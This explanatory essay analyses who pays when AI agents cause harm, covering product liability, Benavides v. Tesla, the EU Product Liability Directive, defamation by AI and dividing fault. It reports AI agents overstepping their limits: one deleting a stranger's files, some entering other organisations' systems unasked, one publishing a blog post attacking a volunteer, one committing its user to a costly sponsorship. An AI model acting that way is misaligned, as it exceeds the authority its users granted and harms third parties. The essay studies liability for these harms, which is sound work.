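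Some scholars want courts to treat AI agents more like employees. The best argument is that a company shouldn't be able to reduce its liability by replacing a clerk with software that does the same job. If customers and strangers could recover for the clerk's mistakes without investigating how the company hired or supervised the clerk, they shouldn't have to investigate how the software was trained. *Employed Algorithms* (2023), by Mihailis Diamantis, makes a similar argument and proposes holding companies liable for algorithms that they control and benefit from.

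In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) oppose applying agency law directly to software because the law governs human agents partly through incentives and penalties, which they consider the wrong tools for software. They would instead use agency law as a list of problems for engineers to solve, such as agents that exceed their authority or serve someone other than their user. They would solve some of these problems in the interfaces through which programs send requests to one another. For example, a storage service could refuse any agent's request to delete a file permanently unless the request came from the file's owner.

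That would have saved Nadia's recordings, and it would work more reliably than the threat of a lawsuit. But it does nothing for her once they are gone. Desai and Riedl also want agents to explain their plans so that users can prevent or correct mistakes, but here the explanation would go to Omar, the user.

Yao borrows more from the law on people who work for others. To classify a harmful step, a court would examine the agent's log and ask four things:

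1. Did a human set a goal?
2. Does a chain of smaller goals or actions connect it to the harmful step?
3. Was the step within the agent's declared abilities and permissions?
4. Did the agent take a high-risk step, such as one that is irreversible or affects third parties, without asking for confirmation?

Omar asked the agent to tidy, and deleting apparent duplicates is an ordinary way to do that. The agent had permission to edit the folder, but it destroyed someone else's files without asking. Yao would treat Omar like a customer who tells an independent contractor what result he wants and leaves the method to them. Such a customer is generally not liable for the contractor's careless methods. A human contractor would then have to pay, but an agent has no money, so Yao would place liability on the developer or deployer that failed to limit what the agent could do.

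If the agent had abandoned the tidying and pursued some aim of its own, Yao would apply the old rule on "frolics". Under that rule, an employer is not liable for harm a delivery driver causes while using the van for a private trip. Yao would therefore not hold the user liable, but would hold the developer liable for a defective design.

This gives sensible results, especially for Omar. However, the analogies support less of the scheme than they seem to, because they explain only why the user should not pay. The case for making the developer pay rests on product liability and on who could have prevented the harm. Yao acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the scheme against actual court decisions. The scheme also depends on logs that the likely defendant controls, so Yao would let courts draw conclusions against a company whose logs are missing or selective.

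More than one party might be liable for the blog post in which an AI agent attacked the volunteer Scott Shambaugh by name. According to Yao, the agent's operator had given it broad freedom to contribute code and write blog posts, and did not review the post before publication. Yao would make the operator's liability depend on how much freedom the operator had knowingly granted and whether there had been warning signs. The developer or deployer might also be liable for letting the agent publish damaging claims unchecked. Shambaugh would still have to show that the post contained false statements of fact and, under US constitutional law, that the person he sued was at least negligent.

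Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain prefer to compare AI systems to dogs. According to Farrar, their framework draws on medieval English law and sorts systems by how dangerous they are and whether a person or organisation can answer for them. "Pomeranians" and "pit bulls" have owners who must pay for the harm the systems cause, with closer regulation for the pit bulls. "Wolves" are dangerous systems that nobody controls. Omar's agent has an identifiable company behind it, so Nadia would know whom to pursue. No court has adopted the comparison for software, but it is attractive because many legal systems make a dog's owner pay without proof of carelessness, and because it doesn't require treating the agent as an employee.

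### Is software a product, and can a bystander sue?

*Product liability* makes a producer liable for harm caused by a defective product. It is often *strict liability*, which applies even if the producer took care. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (2025) lists the three kinds of defect in American law: a faulty design, a manufacturing error, and inadequate instructions or warnings. Nadia would have to prove that the agent is a product, that it was defective when the company supplied it, and that the defect caused a kind of damage the law covers.

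American courts have not settled whether software is a product. The traditional definition centres on tangible goods, and an agent running on a distant server looks more like a service. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed where they concerned defects in its app rather than the ideas the app expressed. Nadia's claim would fit well among those the judge allowed, because she objects to what the agent did to her files, not to anything it wrote.

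Sixty years ago, a person injured by a product she did not buy or use would have faced a serious obstacle to suing its manufacturer. Modern strict product liability began in the 1960s with buyers and users, and an influential 1965 summary of the law took no position on whether it protected anyone else. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), a new car swerved across the road and hit another vehicle. California's highest court let the people in the other vehicle sue the manufacturer. It reasoned that bystanders, if anything, need more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product and choose a reputable seller. Florida followed in 1976, in a case about a woman struck by a reversing road grader.

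*Elmore* closely describes Nadia's position. Omar could have read reviews of the agent, tried it on a few unimportant files or bought a different one, but Nadia did not know it existed.

Herbosch thinks AI agents largely resemble traditional products and that tort law needs specific refinements rather than an overhaul. One refinement is to classify inadequate training data as a manufacturing defect, which would make the producer liable however careful it was. A claimant alleging a faulty design, by contrast, usually has to prove that a better design was available, which can be almost as hard as proving negligence. If the model's training data had too few examples of shared folders for it to learn that similar files may have different owners, Nadia might not have to prove that a better design was available under Herbosch's approach. The classification fits imperfectly, because a manufacturing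 defect traditionally means that one item differs from the rest, while every copy of a badly trained model has the same flaw.

Herbosch also notes that writing on AI liability has focused on physical harm, although such cases make up a small fraction of AI's uses. Case law has the same focus, and the most important recent verdict for a bystander came from a car crash.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S along a rural road in Key Largo, Florida, with its driver-assistance system, Autopilot, switched on. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, were standing beside a parked SUV. McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. His foot was on the accelerator, and the car was going 62 miles an hour when it ran a stop sign and hit the SUV, which struck the couple. Benavides died, and Angulo was severely injured.

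The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out evidence that helped each side. The car had detected the stop sign, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave McGee no audible warning of them and did not brake. According to the owner's manual, the steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads, yet Tesla let drivers use it on roads like this one. But McGee accepted that he was responsible for watching the road, and both sides agreed that an attentive driver could have avoided the crash or made it less serious.

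Tesla also had a record of McGee's misuse of Autopilot. In three months the car had given him 23 "strikeouts" for inattention, many less than ten minutes apart. He would often pull over, put the car in park, then set off again with Autopilot back on. Tesla did not significantly restrict his access. A company with such a record will find it hard to argue that the next lapse was unforeseeable.

The family and Angulo argued that the car's design was defective and its warnings inadequate. In August 2025 the jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette University Law School, *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla*, 2025). It set compensatory damages at about $129 million, of which Tesla owed roughly $43 million (Michigan Public, 2025). It also ordered Tesla to pay $200 million in punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a claimant. McGee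 had already settled with the claimants.

The trial judge refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict, holding that the evidence "more than supports" it, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla appealed to the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's case page, *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), listed the appeal as pending in July 2026.

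Business groups want the appeals court to reverse the verdict. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) explains that Florida courts use two tests for a defect. Under one, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect in a foreseeable use. Under the other, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. The claimants said the car should have blocked Autopilot on that road, watched the driver with a camera and braked for obstacles outside its lane. The Chamber replies that these features were not standard in 2019, that braking for imaginary obstacles is also dangerous, and that such verdicts will discourage companies from adding any safety technology.

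The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have also asked the court to reverse the verdict or, failing that, to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*). That would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

The case is useful to people harmed by AI agents because a jury held a producer partly liable to two bystanders even though its customer had plainly misused the product. A maker of AI agents may find it harder than Tesla did to blame the user, because McGee had a legal duty to watch the road, whereas Omar bought his agent so that he could do something else. Nadia could also pass either of Florida's tests more easily, since people expect a tidying program to leave strangers' files alone, and keeping deleted files for 30 days is an old and cheap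 alternative. But the verdict comes from one jury and may not survive the appeal. It also concerned a death and severe injuries, and a court may be less generous about lost recordings.

### California removes one excuse

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

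AB 316 does not make anyone liable who otherwise would not be. Nadia would still have to prove every part of her claim, and the company could still offer evidence about causation, foreseeability or somebody else's fault. It could argue that no reasonable company would have foreseen what happened, but not that it avoids responsibility because the agent did it. These arguments can sound similar in court. Yao considers the statute an important change but notes that it does not settle how to divide responsibility between user and developer.

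### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. American courts are still divided on that question. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside any commercial activity. Member states must have the directive in their national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. Axios expects it to make compensation easier to get for harm from defective commercial AI software.

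The table applies the Directive's main rules to Nadia's loss, supposing that she lives in Lyon and the company launches the agent in 2027.

| Question | Rule | Nadia's case |
|---|---|---|
| Who may claim? | Any natural person who suffers covered damage; no purchase or contract is necessary | Nadia can claim; the history society, as an organisation, cannot |
| Who pays? | The manufacturer, and the maker of a defective component; an importer or certain others if the manufacturer is outside the EU | The software company, and perhaps the model developer, but not Omar |
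| What damage counts? | Death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, unless it is used exclusively for work; destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes | The family recordings count, but the notes for her book do not |
| What is a defect? | Less safety than a person is entitled to expect or the law requires, taking account of foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning | An agent that permanently deletes other people's files without checking is a good candidate |
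| What evidence can she get? | If she shows that her claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets | The agent's log and the company's tests on shared folders |

The Directive treats data more strictly than other property. It would cover a laptop that Nadia used for both work and family photographs, but it does not cover data used even partly for professional purposes. If a free backup existed, she might also have no financial loss to claim. The Directive does not impose liability for financial loss alone, invasion of privacy or discrimination, although a person may be able to claim for them under other laws.

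Nadia still has to prove the damage, the defect and the link between them. But the court must presume a defect if the company fails to disclose evidence it was ordered to produce, if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of damage, or if it obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use. If the product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect, the court must also presume that the defect caused the damage.

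A further presumption applies if Nadia faces excessive difficulty in proving her case even after disclosure, especially because the technology is complicated. She then need only show that a defect or a causal link is likely. This is probably the Directive's most valuable rule for someone who has never seen the agent's settings. The company can rebut any of these presumptions with its own evidence.

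The company can still escape liability if scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, although member states may restrict this defence. An AI company will be tempted to use it whenever a model behaves unexpectedly. The Directive also limits the defence that the product was not defective when it was released, so a manufacturer that still controls the software remains liable for defects that its updates introduce.

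An agent launched before the deadline stays under the 1985 directive, which did not mention software. The new rules may apply if an update or continued learning substantially modifies the agent. Claims against Omar, or against a deployer that is not a manufacturer, still depend on each country's ordinary law of fault. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive to make such claims easier to prove, but announced in 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal.

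### Why hacking law fits agents badly

If a person had broken into the society's folder and wiped it, Nadia would probably think first of criminal law. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which Amazon invoked against Perplexity, creates crimes and also lets some victims sue. Stanciuc reports that legal experts consider the Act's intent requirement hard to apply to an agent acting on its own.

The Act's offences depend on a person's state of mind. A typical one requires someone to access a computer intentionally and without authorisation, and another requires someone to knowingly send a command and intentionally cause damage. Omar intended to tidy his own files. The software company's employees did not know the folder existed. The agent sent the command that did the damage, but the law does not recognise it as a person who can intend anything.

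Nadia has two further problems. Omar was allowed to edit the folder, so the access was probably authorised. The part of the Act that allows private lawsuits excludes claims for negligent software design, which is the most natural description of her complaint.

The problem is more serious when an agent actually breaks in. In the July incidents at Hugging Face and at the organisations that Claude models entered, the agents did things that would have looked like hacking if a person had done them, but the companies had not asked them to attack those targets. Stanciuc quotes Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, who says that "no one could be liable under current law" for such acts. His claim is more persuasive about the crime of hacking than about civil liability. Read literally, it goes too far for civil cases, since a company that leaves a test environment connected to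 the internet may well be negligent.

A prosecutor might infer intent from what a company did afterwards. An executive who learns that an agent keeps breaking into other people's systems, but continues to run it unchanged, begins to look as if they intend the break-ins. In 2024, the law professors Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin suggested a broader approach, which would judge AI programs by objective standards of behaviour, since programs have no intentions, and hold the people behind them responsible. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make developers liable for failing to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities, so liability would depend on the care developers took rather than on their intent.

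### Is existing law enough?

The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new regulations. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told Congress in September 2026 that the best guarantee of safety is for creators to be "liable for what they build and generate", and the former White House adviser David Sacks has argued that existing liability law works better than new rules. Liability gives companies a reason to look for dangers that no regulator has thought of, whereas a regulator has to guess in advance which precautions an agent needs. General tort rules also apply to new technology without new legislation.

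Others reach a similar view without sharing the administration's politics. Herbosch argues that tort law has coped with comparable difficulties before. Most of IMDA's working group thought the common law, with some adaptation, could deal with many incidents, though the group expected claimants to have serious trouble with evidence and cost. Ryan Clarkson, whose firm sues AI companies, told Axios that existing consumer protection and product liability law can cover much of what is needed.

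Weil also favours liability, so his disagreement with the administration is narrower than it first appears. In *The Case for AI Liability* (2025), he answered Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar who thought it premature to rely on tort law while the norms of AI are still forming. Frazier also supported a federal moratorium on state AI regulation, which Weil feared would leave a vacuum. Weil objects to the law as it stands, and in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (2026) he calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for what their systems do and for catastrophic risks.

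He explained the difficulty with negligence in earlier work. Nobody yet knows how to make a powerful model reliably do what people intend, so a developer could take every reasonable precaution and still release a dangerous one. A court would then find no missing precaution. Ryan Calo, another law professor, told Axios that courts are unlikely to fill this gap by imposing strict liability on AI makers, at least if they see AI as socially useful. He expects claimants to have to prove negligence in testing, release, monitoring or safeguards, though the standards for all of these are still emerging. He also thinks negligence can push companies towards better controls, as it has in computer security. Rossini (2026), in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?*, finds that essential gaps remain, especially for the developers of AI models.

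Much of this dispute depends on how often an agent will cause harm even when everyone has taken reasonable care. Several of the known incidents, such as the false murder tip and Anthropic's misconfigured security tests, look like ordinary human mistakes, which negligence law has long dealt with. As companies fix the obvious ones, a larger share of the remaining harm may come from agents whose makers could not reasonably have prevented it, and Weil's argument would apply to more cases. It would not apply to Nadia's, because a prompt or a 30-day bin would probably have saved her files.

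## Which losses would liability law leave unpaid?

Someone harmed by an AI agent can prove that a company was careless and still receive nothing. Courts exclude some kinds of loss from negligence law. Even a good claim may cost more to bring than it is worth, and whoever owes the money may be unable to pay.

### Lost money without injury or damage

Ben had to buy a second ticket after an AI agent cancelled his seat. He wasn't hurt and he still had all his belongings, so this was a *pure economic loss*, meaning lost money that does not result from injury to the claimant's own body or property. In England and most of the United States, people generally cannot recover such a loss from a stranger who carelessly caused it.

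In English negligence law, a business can generally recover lost profit only if the loss results from damage to its property. In *Spartan Steel v. Martin* (1973), workmen digging up a road in Birmingham cut the power cable to a factory that was melting steel. The Court of Appeal made their employer pay for the spoiled metal and the profit the factory would have made on it, but not the £1,767 the factory would have earned from four more melts while the power was off. A shop that loses a day's sales because an AI agent has taken its cloud service offline has suffered much the same kind of loss as the factory did on those four melts.

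The usual reason for the rule is that financial losses can spread without a natural limit. A falling barrel can hit only the people beneath it, but when an outage stops a shop's sales, its supplier may lose an order and the supplier's driver a shift. In *Ultramares v. Touche* (1931), a case about careless accountants, the American judge Benjamin Cardozo warned of liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class". Economists add that one business's lost sale is often a competitor's gain, so the loss to society may be small.

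Critics reply that a careless company can then ignore most of the harm it does. The competitor's gain does not compensate the shop either.

Courts make exceptions, mostly where few people could claim. Under *Hedley Byrne v. Heller* (1963), someone who gives careless information can be liable to a person they knew would rely on it. This could help people who deal directly with an agent. Yao describes an agent whose user had asked it to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. Overnight, it agreed to pay about $31,000 for a sponsorship. The user said he could not pay that much, and eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Anyone who had turned away another sponsor because of the agent's promise could argue that they had relied on it.

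Ben did not rely on anything the agent told him. His best precedent in England may be *White v. Jones* (1995), in which a solicitor delayed changing a will and the client died before it was done, so the client's two daughters lost £9,000 each. The House of Lords made the solicitor's firm pay them, although they were not its clients. Ben's name was on the booking, so he was identifiable in advance, as the daughters were, and the fear of endless claims hardly applies. But the solicitor had taken on a task meant to benefit the daughters, whereas Ana's agent was working only for Ana.

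The law also makes people pay for economic loss they cause deliberately, for example by fraud, but nobody intended Ben to lose his seat. He might have a better chance of compensation in France, which has no general rule against recovering pure economic loss.

### The passengers stranded by CrowdStrike

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. No AI agent played a part, but the outage left many air passengers in Ben's position, with a cancelled flight and no contract with CrowdStrike. Delta said the disruption affected 1.3 million of its customers. If each had lost $500, the total for that one airline would have been $650 million, which illustrates Cardozo's worry.

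According to Bloomberg Tax's *CrowdStrike Defeats Air Traveler Class Action Over Mass Outage* (2025), passengers brought a class action in Texas seeking compensation for new flights, taxis, hotel rooms, medication and missed work. A federal judge dismissed the suit on 18 June 2025.

The judge relied on the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, not the rule about pure economic loss. The Act overrides state law on airlines' prices, routes and services. CrowdStrike (2025) explained that Congress wanted to prevent inconsistent state laws governing the industry. *CrowdStrike Stranded Passengers*, a post on the travel blog View from the Wing, objects that a law that usually shields airlines now also protects a software company.

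The passengers appealed, but on 20 May 2026 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the dismissal in *Del Rio v. CrowdStrike* without giving reasons. The court chose not to publish the decision as a precedent, so the case leaves open whether CrowdStrike was careless and whether passengers could have recovered without the 1978 Act.

The same argument could defeat Ben's claim in an American court, because a cancelled seat is arguably an airline service. The Supreme Court held in *American Airlines v. Wolens* (1995) that the Act still lets passengers sue an airline for breaking its own promises. Ben's contract with the airline may therefore be worth more than any claim against the company whose agent made the mistake. Delta, which had a contract with CrowdStrike, also did better than its passengers. In May 2025 a Georgia judge let it pursue claims including gross negligence.

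### When an agent writes something false

Defamation law can compensate people for lost business even if nobody has touched their property. According to Judge Adams (2026) in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, a claimant in Delaware must show that the defendant published a defamatory statement about them to a third party who would understand its defamatory meaning, and that they suffered an injury.

American constitutional law also requires proof of fault. A public figure must prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. A private person generally has to prove at least negligence. The statement must also assert a fact. Calling the volunteer Scott Shambaugh a gatekeeper might count as opinion, but accusing him of taking bribes to reject code would not.

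The publisher has to be a person or company that runs the agent or supplies its text. Section 230, a 1996 law, usually protects American websites from liability for what other people post. Volokh and Bambauer, in *Can AI Libel You*, argue that it doesn't protect a company from liability for text its own AI generates. It would probably still protect a website that only hosts an agent's post.

Fault is harder to prove, because often no human has read the text before it appears. According to Judge Adams, a public figure suing a company must ultimately show actual malice in the people there who were responsible for the publication. If an agent writes and posts an accusation without human review, nobody at the company knows that it exists, let alone that it is false. A private claimant could argue that it was careless to let the agent publish accusations unchecked.

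ChatGPT falsely told a journalist that the radio host Mark Walters had embezzled money. Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, arguing that it was negligent to release a product it knew made things up. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025), the court rejected this argument because it would amount to strict liability. OpenAI's extensive warnings about false answers also counted against Walters. The journalist had not believed the claim, and Walters could not show that it had caused him any loss.

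Wolf River Electric, a solar panel installer in Minnesota, has a stronger case. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above search results, included the claim that the state's attorney general was suing the company over deceptive sales practices. PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims* reports that no government had ever sued the company. Sales staff noticed cancelled contracts in late 2024, and former customers said they had backed out after searching on Google. Text that Google's software generated for other people harmed Wolf River, although AI Overviews is not an agent.

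The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026) describes a customer who ended a $150,000 contract with Wolf River even though its chief executive assured them the story was false. Wolf River said it had lost $24.7 million in 2024 and later estimated its total damages at $110 million to $210 million. Unlike Walters, Wolf River appears to be a private figure with evidence of actual losses.

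Wolf River sued Google in March 2025, and the parties spent months disputing which court should hear the case. Google tried to move it to federal court but missed the 30-day deadline. On 9 January 2026 a federal judge sent it back to Minnesota state court without considering whether Google was liable.

Complaining to the company first strengthens a defamation claim. Robert Starbuck, an activist, wrote to Google's legal department twice before its AI produced the 22 statements he is suing over, including invented accusations of sexual assault. On 24 July 2026 Judge Adams refused to dismiss the case, partly because Google might have known about the problem and done nothing. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes a similar claim by James Keene, a former FBI operative. Keene says Google apologised privately in 2025 for calling him a convicted murderer but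 kept publishing other falsehoods about him until September 2026. A federal judge has let part of his case proceed.

A German court has held Google liable for false claims in AI Overviews. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that the overviews had linked two Munich publishers to fraudulent schemes, and that Google did not correct the claims after a formal demand. Foo reported on 12 June 2026 that Google would appeal (*Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*).

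These complaints work against a service that keeps repeating a falsehood, but they are less useful if an agent makes one false statement and the harm follows immediately. Marta, the café owner, lost her outdoor tables as soon as an agent's false complaint reached the city. Many legal systems also protect people who report suspected wrongdoing to the authorities, unless they knew the report was false or didn't care whether it was true. This may protect Tom, who gave the agent its instruction but knew nothing about the invented detail. Marta's lost takings are a pure economic loss, so she might not recover them in negligence either.

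### Small losses and expensive evidence

Suppose Ben's second ticket cost $600 and he has an even chance of recovering that in court. His claim is worth $300 on average, which might pay for an hour of a lawyer's time. American claimants usually pay their own lawyers even if they win. A small claims court is cheaper, but he would still have to name the right defendant and explain what its software did.

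Companies also take less care when small losses go unclaimed. In the earlier example of the file-tidying agent, a 5-cent warning prompt would prevent most of an expected loss of 20 cents per job. A company that had to pay for all the losses would add the prompt. But if only one owner in ten sued and won, the company would expect to pay 2 cents per job, so leaving the prompt out would be cheaper.

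A class action lets many people share the cost of suing. American companies often use their terms of service to stop customers from suing as a group, but those terms do not stop non-users. Members of a class must still have enough in common for one trial to settle the main questions. That is plausible if one outage cuts off ten thousand people, but much less so if an agent invents a different detail in each of a thousand complaints.

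Some privacy losses may also go unpaid. European data protection law allows compensation for distress as well as for lost money. The EU's Court of Justice held in the *Österreichische Post* case (2023) that the harm need not reach a minimum level of seriousness, but claimants must prove that they were harmed. If an agent sends someone's address to a stranger, that person may have a valid claim that is worth less than the cost of bringing it.

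Evidence is harder to get when the defendant has the logs. Starbuck, who sued Google over false statements its AI made about him, needs to show that other people saw them, but Google is better placed to know what its AI told its users. He therefore relied partly on the AI's own statement that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 people. Google objected that he could not accuse the AI of routinely making things up and then ask the court to believe this claim.

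Judge Adams let the allegation stand because Delaware requires only that a claim be possible at that stage, while federal courts require it to be plausible. Starbuck can now ask for Google's records, but he still has to prove his case. His lawyer accepted that they may have to name and question two people who approached Starbuck about the statements. In the Walters case, OpenAI's expert explained how ChatGPT worked, and Walters offered no evidence in reply. A person with a small loss could rarely afford their own expert.

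### Defendants who are missing, abroad or broke

Shambaugh could easily show that the attack on him was public, but he didn't know whom to sue. American claimants can sue an unnamed "John Doe" and ask the court to make a website or internet provider identify the account holder. But courts protect anonymous speakers. In *Doe v. Cahill* (2005), Delaware's highest court required claimants to produce substantial evidence of defamation before it would order anyone to reveal a critic's name. Even with a court order, there might be no useful account to trace if the operator ran the agent on a home computer and hid the connection.

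A claimant who identifies an operator abroad may still not be paid. One court has to accept jurisdiction, and another court, where the defendant has assets, may then have to enforce the judgment. Since 2010, American courts have refused to enforce foreign defamation judgments unless the foreign law protected free speech as well as American law does, or the claimant would also have won under American law. This matters little in a case against Google, which has assets in Europe, but it could make a European defamation judgment worthless against an individual in Ohio who has none there.

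A defendant may also be unable to pay. Many people who run an agent for private errands could not pay a $100,000 judgment, and a start-up may spend its investors' money before a trial ends. Unless the defendant has insurance, the claimant may be paid in full only if someone else is also liable.

### Who pays a penniless defendant's share?

Suppose the agent that deleted Nadia's files caused her a $100,000 loss, and a court treats the lost data as damage it can compensate. A jury puts 60% of the fault on the software company that deployed the agent, 30% on Omar, the agent's user, and 10% on Nadia for not keeping a backup. Omar has no money. How much Nadia receives depends on which rule her state uses.

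| Rule | Calculation | Nadia receives |
|---|---|---|
| Each defendant pays only its own share | The company pays 60% | $60,000 |
| *Joint and several liability*, under which she can collect everything from either defendant | The company pays 60% plus Omar's 30% | $90,000 |
| The company and Nadia split Omar's share in proportion to their fault | The company pays 60% plus six sevenths of Omar's 30% | About $85,714 |
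| *Contributory negligence*, under which any fault by the claimant bars the claim | Nadia's 10% defeats her claim | $0 |

Only a few American jurisdictions, including Maryland and Virginia, still use contributory negligence. In most others, Nadia's share of the fault would reduce her award but would defeat her claim only if it were about half or more. Some states apply joint and several liability only to a defendant with at least 51% of the fault. Nadia would receive $90,000 in those states, but if the jury moved ten percentage points of fault from the company to Omar, the company would owe only its own 50% and she would lose $40,000.

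Under joint and several liability, a company only 1% at fault could have to pay almost the whole loss if everyone else liable were penniless. The argument for the rule is that someone has to bear the missing share, and it should be a careless company rather than the person it harmed. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies this rule to companies liable for the same damage. Colorado has instead chosen to divide fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination cases from 2027.

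### Where jurors put the blame for an AI's mistake

Real juries cannot assign fault to an AI system, so verdicts do not show whether jurors want to, or whom they blame instead. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim*, studied both questions in a preregistered experiment, publishing their hypotheses and planned analysis before collecting data. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors, and each judged two of four invented cases, producing 398 records.

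In every case, the victim lost $100,000 and sued both the AI system's user and the company that deployed it:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan posted cloned recordings of an influencer's voice, and a scammer used one to make her husband pay a ransom.
- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and a friend's advice to fast, and ended up in hospital.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded an author's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers.
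- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI agent to fix his website, and it deleted a neighbouring shop's files from their shared server.

The participants learned a simple legal test of fault, then divided 100% of the fault among the victim, the deployer, the user and the AI system. Next, they learned that they could not blame the AI system, and divided the fault again among the other three. Finally, they learned rules like those in the table and divided the fault once more, while a calculator showed how much each defendant would owe.

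About 36% of participants blamed the AI system in at least one case. They blamed it in 97 of the 389 records that passed an attention check, most often in the manuscript and data-loss cases. When they could no longer blame the AI, they often shifted its share of the blame to someone other than the deployer.

How often this happened depends on what counts as moving the blame. One participant in the manuscript case originally gave the victim 10%, the deployer 40%, the user 35% and the AI 15%. If the deployer had taken over the AI's whole share, its share would have risen to 55%. By that standard, blame moved to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 records, or 73%. But a juror might instead scale up the three remaining shares in proportion, to about 12%, 47% and 41%. The victim or user received more than this proportional share in 26 of 95 records, or 27%.

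In their actual second answer, the participant assigned 25% of the fault to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. If each defendant paid only its own share and the user had no money, the victim would receive $30,000, compared with $55,000 if the deployer had taken the AI's share. Joint and several liability would raise the payment to $75,000, but it still could not compensate the victim for the 15 percentage points of fault that had moved to them.

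Learning about the money changed few verdicts. Of 258 records from participants taught a rule with a sharp cut-off, 10 crossed it, changing whether the victim or a defendant bore a large part of the loss. In the comparison group, 3 of 131 did. The overall shift in the victim's favour was 3.9 percentage points, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 7.6. Participants who explained their change mostly gave new reasons about the facts and did not mention the money. One lowered the victim's share of the blame from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to keep an award, and gave almost the same explanation as before.

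Nguyen and colleagues conclude that legislators could apply joint and several liability to careless deployers and users of generative AI without much risk that jurors would invent fault to help victims. Oregon and Nevada already make similar exceptions for some environmental harm. However, the evidence that jurors would not invent fault is fairly weak, because the estimated effects of the individual rules were imprecise, and for one rule the data are consistent with a shift of almost 15 percentage points.

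The experiment has other limits. Its participants all had university degrees, read short descriptions online and decided without lawyers, witnesses or other jurors. No comparison group divided the fault twice with the AI still on the list, so some participants may simply have changed their minds. In two of the four cases, the facts showed that the deployer had not caused the harm, so giving it the AI's share of the fault would not obviously have been right. Every victim could also have prevented the loss, for example by keeping a backup. Jurors may find it harder to blame Ben, who could have done nothing to prevent his.

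### How likely payment is for each kind of loss

The table assumes that the claimant can identify a defendant who has money, except in the last row.

| Loss | Is payment likely? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Bodily injury | Yes, if the claimant proves carelessness or a defective product | Showing what caused the injury |
| Damage to physical property | Yes, on the same condition | The cost of proof may exceed the damage |
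| Deleted data | Fairly likely for private data under the new EU rules; uncertain in the US | Whether data counts as property, and what it was worth |
| Extra expense or lost income alone, as with Ben's ticket | Usually not from a stranger | The rule on pure economic loss |
| Damage to reputation | Sometimes, especially for a private claimant with provable losses | Showing fault when no human read the text |
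| Breach of privacy | Sometimes | Proving actual harm, often for a small award |
| Small losses spread over many people | Rarely, unless they can sue as a group | Each claim costs more than it is worth |
| Any loss caused by an unknown or penniless operator | Only if someone else is also liable and can pay | Finding that person, and the rule for dividing fault |

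## Could payment be made without proving fault?

Proving carelessness is often the most expensive part of a claim about an AI agent, and sometimes nobody was careless. Strict liability, which already applies to some product claims, removes the need for that proof. Under compulsory insurance, an insurer covers anyone who might have to pay. A compensation fund pays eligible people from a pool of money, without requiring them to sue a wrongdoer.

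| | Incentive to take care | Speed | Who may still go unpaid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | Strong, up to the value of the company's assets | Slow if the case goes to court | Victims of unknown or penniless defendants |
| Compulsory insurance | Good if careful companies pay lower premiums | Fairly quick once it is clear who owes what | People whose kind of loss the policy excludes, or who must prove fault and can't |
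| Compensation fund | Weak if every company pays the same rate | Potentially quick, though some funds take years | People whose loss is not on the fund's list, or who can't prove its cause |

### Strict liability and dangerous activities

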